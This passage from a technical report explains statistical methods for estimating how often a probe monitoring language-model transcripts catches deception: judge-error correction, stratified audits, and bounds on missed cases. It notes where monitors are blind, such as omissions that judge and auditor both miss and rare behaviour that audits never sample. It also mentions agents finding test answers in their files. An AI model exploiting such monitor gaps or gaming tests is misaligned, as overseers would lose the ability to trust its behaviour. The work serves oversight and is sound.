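In the larger set, the judge labels a transcript deceptive with probability π(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − π)ρ₀, the sum of the first column. The method estimates π, ρ₁ and ρ₀ by finding the values that make all the observed labels most likely, while keeping each error rate within an interval calculated from the human-labelled examples.

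Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals. Suppose people label 1,000 random transcripts and find that 20 are deceptive and 980 are honest. If the judge caught 16 of the deceptive ones and wrongly marked 10 of the honest ones, the method would take the judge's miss rate to be between 13% and 33% and its false-label rate to be between 0.75% and 1.5%. More human labels would narrow both intervals.

They tested the method on two main tasks, estimating how often a toxic-comment classifier was wrong and how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that did not impose limits. A second version, which groups the examples by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group, reduced the error by up to about 23% on the first task and by more than 30% on the second. The gains were largest when there were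 few human labels.

The method accepts some bias in return for less random variation. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler case, with error rates fixed at slightly wrong values, and find that the resulting bias doesn't disappear as data accumulates. When 2% of transcripts are deceptive, an error in the false-label rate causes 49 times as much bias as an equal error in the miss rate. Their analysis doesn't cover intervals estimated from the same human labels that the method reuses. It also assumes that both sets are random samples from the same traffic, and that the judge has the same pair of error rates throughout each group.

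The result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound, and each 75% interval has roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the true error rate. A team could estimate the detection rate by applying the method separately to flagged and unflagged transcripts and comparing the numbers of deceptive ones. This would avoid assuming that the probe's errors are independent of the judge's, but Shen and colleagues did not test this approach.

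### Correcting cheap labels with an audit

Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's labels as a first guess and uses an audit to measure their average error. It doesn't require a model of how the judge goes wrong. For the share of deceptive transcripts, the estimate is

judge's share in the whole collection − average of (judge's label − true label) in the audit

In the audit of 1,000 transcripts above, the judge made 10 false positives and 4 misses, so the average difference is (10 − 4)/1,000 = 0.6 percentage points and the estimate is 2.58% − 0.6% = 1.98%. The method is unbiased whether the judge's errors are random or systematic, as long as the audit is a random sample and its labels are correct. For example, if most of the judge's misses are omissions, a random audit will, on average, include those misses in proportion to how often they occur.

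Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one. They also compare it with a refined version, called PPI++, which gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative:

share in the audit + λ × (judge's share in the whole collection − judge's share in the audit)

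In the worked example, the best value of λ is about 0.62, the same as the shrinkage factor 1 − α − β. The standard error is 0.44 percentage points with the audit labels alone, 0.37 with the basic method and 0.32 with PPI++. With PPI++, the judge's 100,000 labels roughly double the audit's effective sample size, which is useful but doesn't replace a larger audit.

The intervals can still miss the true value when the judge is poor and the audit is small. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but with Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, just below that interval.

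### A small audit by strata

A random audit of 1,000 transcripts would contain only about 20 deceptive ones. If the probe flagged 18 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Auditors would spend most of their time on transcripts that both the probe and the judge classify as honest, nearly all of which are in fact honest.

The team can use its labels better by dividing the transcripts into groups, or strata, and sampling each group separately. The next table divides them by the judge's label and the probe's decision. The team estimates the number of deceptive transcripts in each group by multiplying the share found in that group's audit sample by the group's size.

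| Judge's label | Probe | Transcripts | Audited | Found deceptive | Estimated deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Flagged | 1,450 | 100 | 99 | 1,436 |
| Deceptive | Not flagged | 1,130 | 200 | 28 | 158 |
| Honest | Flagged | 1,330 | 200 | 54 | 359 |
| Honest | Not flagged | 96,090 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The probe caught an estimated 1,795 deceptive transcripts and missed 158, so its estimated detection rate is 92%. The standard error with this design is about 4.1 points, and a random audit would need 2,600 labels to match it. It doesn't matter whether the probe and the judge make the same errors, because the auditors check every combination of their decisions.

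A standard rule, Neyman allocation, is to sample each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its true labels. When the detection rate is 90%, an error in the number of missed transcripts also shifts the estimated rate nine times as much as an equal error in the number caught. The best allocation would therefore put about 800 of the 1,000 labels in the last group, lowering the standard error to 3.5 points. But the team would need to know roughly how many deceptive transcripts each group contained before labeling began.

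Grouping by probe score as well can help, because deceptive transcripts that the probe narrowly missed should have scores just below the threshold. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a central bank's project to find paragraphs about wages in its notes of conversations with companies. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of the estimated detection rate from 0.034 to 0.014.

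Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much each refinement helps. They simulated audits on fully human-labeled datasets, so they could compare each estimate with the correct value. On human preference data, sampling without score bands gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling proportionally from ten bands. With the bands in place, the best linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

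Sampling some bands more heavily could reduce or increase the error. For one question-answering system, the automatic scores in the top band were near certainty, but people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported by their sources. A rule that gave fewer labels to confident bands cut this band from 25 labels to 5 and raised the error by 72%. In a deception audit, the same rule would assign few labels to transcripts that the judge and the probe both confidently score as honest, which is where any deception they both miss would be. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), which introduced the combined method, reports that unequal sampling helps when the variance actually differs between groups.

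### When an audit finds nothing

The auditors found no deception in the last group, but that doesn't mean there is none. If a share q of a group is deceptive, the chance of finding none in n random transcripts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 transcripts without an error, the limit is 0.6%. That sounds small, but 0.6% of 96,090 is about 570 missed transcripts, enough to reduce the detection rate from 92% to 71%, even if the estimates for the other three groups were exactly right. A random audit in which the probe had flagged 18 of 20 deceptive transcripts would support a lower limit of 72%. Dividing the transcripts into groups has improved the estimate here, but not the guarantee.

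A guaranteed bound on the monitor's error requires many labels from unflagged transcripts, however the audit is designed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies the same problem in filters that select documents for review. It proves that labels on the selected documents alone can't give a useful bound on what the filter missed, because those labels would be the same whether none or all of the other documents were relevant.

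They also prove a minimum number of labels. Suppose a probe has missed nothing and the team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it missed fewer than 100 of the 97,220 transcripts it didn't flag. Any valid audit that succeeds at least 95% of the time needs an average of at least 875 labels from the unflagged transcripts, even if it uses earlier results to choose each one. A simple random sample needs about 2,870.

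For the detection rate, they combine a lower limit C on the number of deceptive transcripts flagged with an upper limit M on the number missed:

detection rate ≥ C / (C + M)

If auditors check 300 flagged transcripts and find 194 deceptive, and check 700 unflagged ones and find 1 deceptive, then C is about 1,640 and M is about 770. The detection rate is then at least 68%, with 95% confidence. If they instead find 324 deceptive transcripts among 500 flagged ones and 6 among 3,000 unflagged ones, this lower limit rises to 80%.

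The team has to finalize the probe and its threshold before seeing the audit labels. If the team then lowers the threshold to catch transcripts the monitor missed in the audit, the old audit no longer gives a valid bound for the new monitor, and the team needs fresh labels.

Collecting enough positives is hard in practice. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested language-model scanners that look for problems such as an agent finding the answer to a test in its files. They calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed positives to estimate a scanner's detection rate usefully, which would mean reading about 1,000 random transcripts if a tenth had the problem, or about 5,000 at the 2% rate in the worked example.

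Mohl and colleagues sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, then weighted them to match the full collection. They still had difficulty reaching their target. One scanner, used to detect broken tools, had an estimated detection rate of 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

### What no audit can bound

All the guarantees above assume that auditors label correctly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state this as a formal condition and offer a limited extension for auditors known to recognise at least a certain share of positives. Allowing for missed problems increases the sample needed. With perfect labels, 59 problem-free transcripts are enough to rule out a problem rate above 5%. Mohl and colleagues required about 75 for human graders, whom they assumed to catch 80% of problems, and about 120 for scanners, which they assumed to catch half.

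But the auditors' own detection rate has to be estimated separately. If the auditors and the judge both consider every omission honest, the audit will find no deceptive omissions among the judge's negatives, and a larger audit will only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. This is more likely when the auditor is a second language model, since language models often make the same mistakes. Human auditors can also be influenced by the outputs they are checking. In Mohl and colleagues' study, the graders could see the scanners' outputs, and the researchers acknowledge that the human labels may include undetected misses. Auditors who label before seeing the judge's verdict or the probe's score avoid one source of shared error, but they and the judge may still share a misunderstanding of what counts as deception.

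An audit also can't measure how well the probe detects behaviour that isn't in the sample. If one kind of deception occurs in 1 of 100,000 transcripts, a random audit of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including an example. The audit does put an upper bound on how common such behaviour is in the traffic it sampled, but the bound doesn't apply after the model is retrained, its users change or it starts using new tools.

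Teams can test for some missing kinds of positives by writing examples themselves. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a bound for tests in which the team generates variants of known positives, such as paraphrases. If the team randomly picks one variant of each of 300 positives and the monitor flags all 300, the average miss rate on such variants is at most 1.2%, with 97.5% confidence. The bound applies only to the kinds of variant the team chose to generate.

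### What a monitoring report should state

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting results that depend on a language-model judge. For a probe used as a monitor, the report should include:

- The definition of the behaviour, the model and traffic sampled, and the number of transcripts left out, with the share of those that the probe flagged.
- The version of the probe and its threshold, and whether the team fixed both before seeing the audit labels.
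- The number of transcripts for each combination of the judge's label and the probe's decision, so that readers can calculate the bounds themselves.
- The judge's miss rate and false-label rate, with intervals, and whether auditors measured them on the same model's transcripts.
- The uncorrected and corrected detection and false-alarm rates, and the range that remains if the probe and judge share errors.
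- The number of transcripts audited in each group and the number found deceptive, with an upper limit wherever the auditors found none.
- Who the auditors were, how often they disagreed, and whether they saw the judge's label or the probe's score.
- Separate detection rates for outright lies, omissions and other known kinds of deception, and a list of the kinds that the audit didn't contain.

When these figures indicate a weak judge or an unstable correction, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable number. In the worked example, the team could report an estimated detection rate of 92%, but would have to add that its audit doesn't rule out a rate of 71%.
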